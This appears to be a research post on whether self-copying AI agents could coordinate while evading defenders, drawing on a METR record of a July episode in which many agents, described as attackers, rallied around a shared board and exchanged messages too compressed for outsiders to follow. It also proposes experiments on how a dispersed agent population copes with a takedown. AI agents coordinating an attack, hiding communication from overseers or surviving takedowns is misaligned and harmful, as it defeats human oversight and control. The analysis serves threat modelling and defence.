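A commenter on *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* asked how an agent that employs copies of itself could control them well enough to keep them from going rogue and getting noticed, an objection that botnet history also suggests. Botnet operators kept control by giving their bots no choices. AI copies that can make choices may diverge, and defenders can watch for, forge or block any message the copies send to stay coordinated.

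The July record contains many coordination problems. Agents duplicated work, overwrote each other's files, spread false forecasts and confused one another's names, even though they had a shared board and fast connections. They had identical weights but different interests, since an agent with a large budget had more to lose from a risky experiment than one about to finish. METR also judges that the group reached results that even long-running single agents could not have reached. If so, copies without a common channel would not have reached those results.

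Shared weights may instead remove most of the difficulty of coordinating. More than 90% of the established agents joined one project within hours, and few were ordered to. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. Agents also understood messages so compressed that they should have meant little to an outsider. METR suggests they may have had the context because they were instances of the same or similar models.

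From this evidence, shared weights seem to have helped the agents agree quickly on a goal but helped them much less in pursuing it together. The quick agreement may have had other causes, though. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR's brief did not allow it to investigate this.

Experiments could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could give copies of one model the same problem without letting them communicate, and measure how often their choices fit together. If shared weights are enough for coordination, the choices should fit nearly as well as those of copies that can communicate, and much better than those of a mixture of different models. If dispersal hampers coordination, performance should drop as messages are delayed, lost or forged, and drop further as the copies' tasks and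 histories diverge. Researchers could also cut off communication halfway through a project and see what the group does, because a dispersed population would face that in any serious takedown.

Some of the evidence may already exist. OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the main board and found 1,196 transcripts, of which 122 (about 10 per cent) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR puts Sol's share of the attackers at about 5 per cent. Sol agents may have been less willing to follow a crowd made up mostly of another model, or they may have run at different times or on smaller budgets. OpenAI has records of each agent's start time and budget, and these would distinguish the two explanations.
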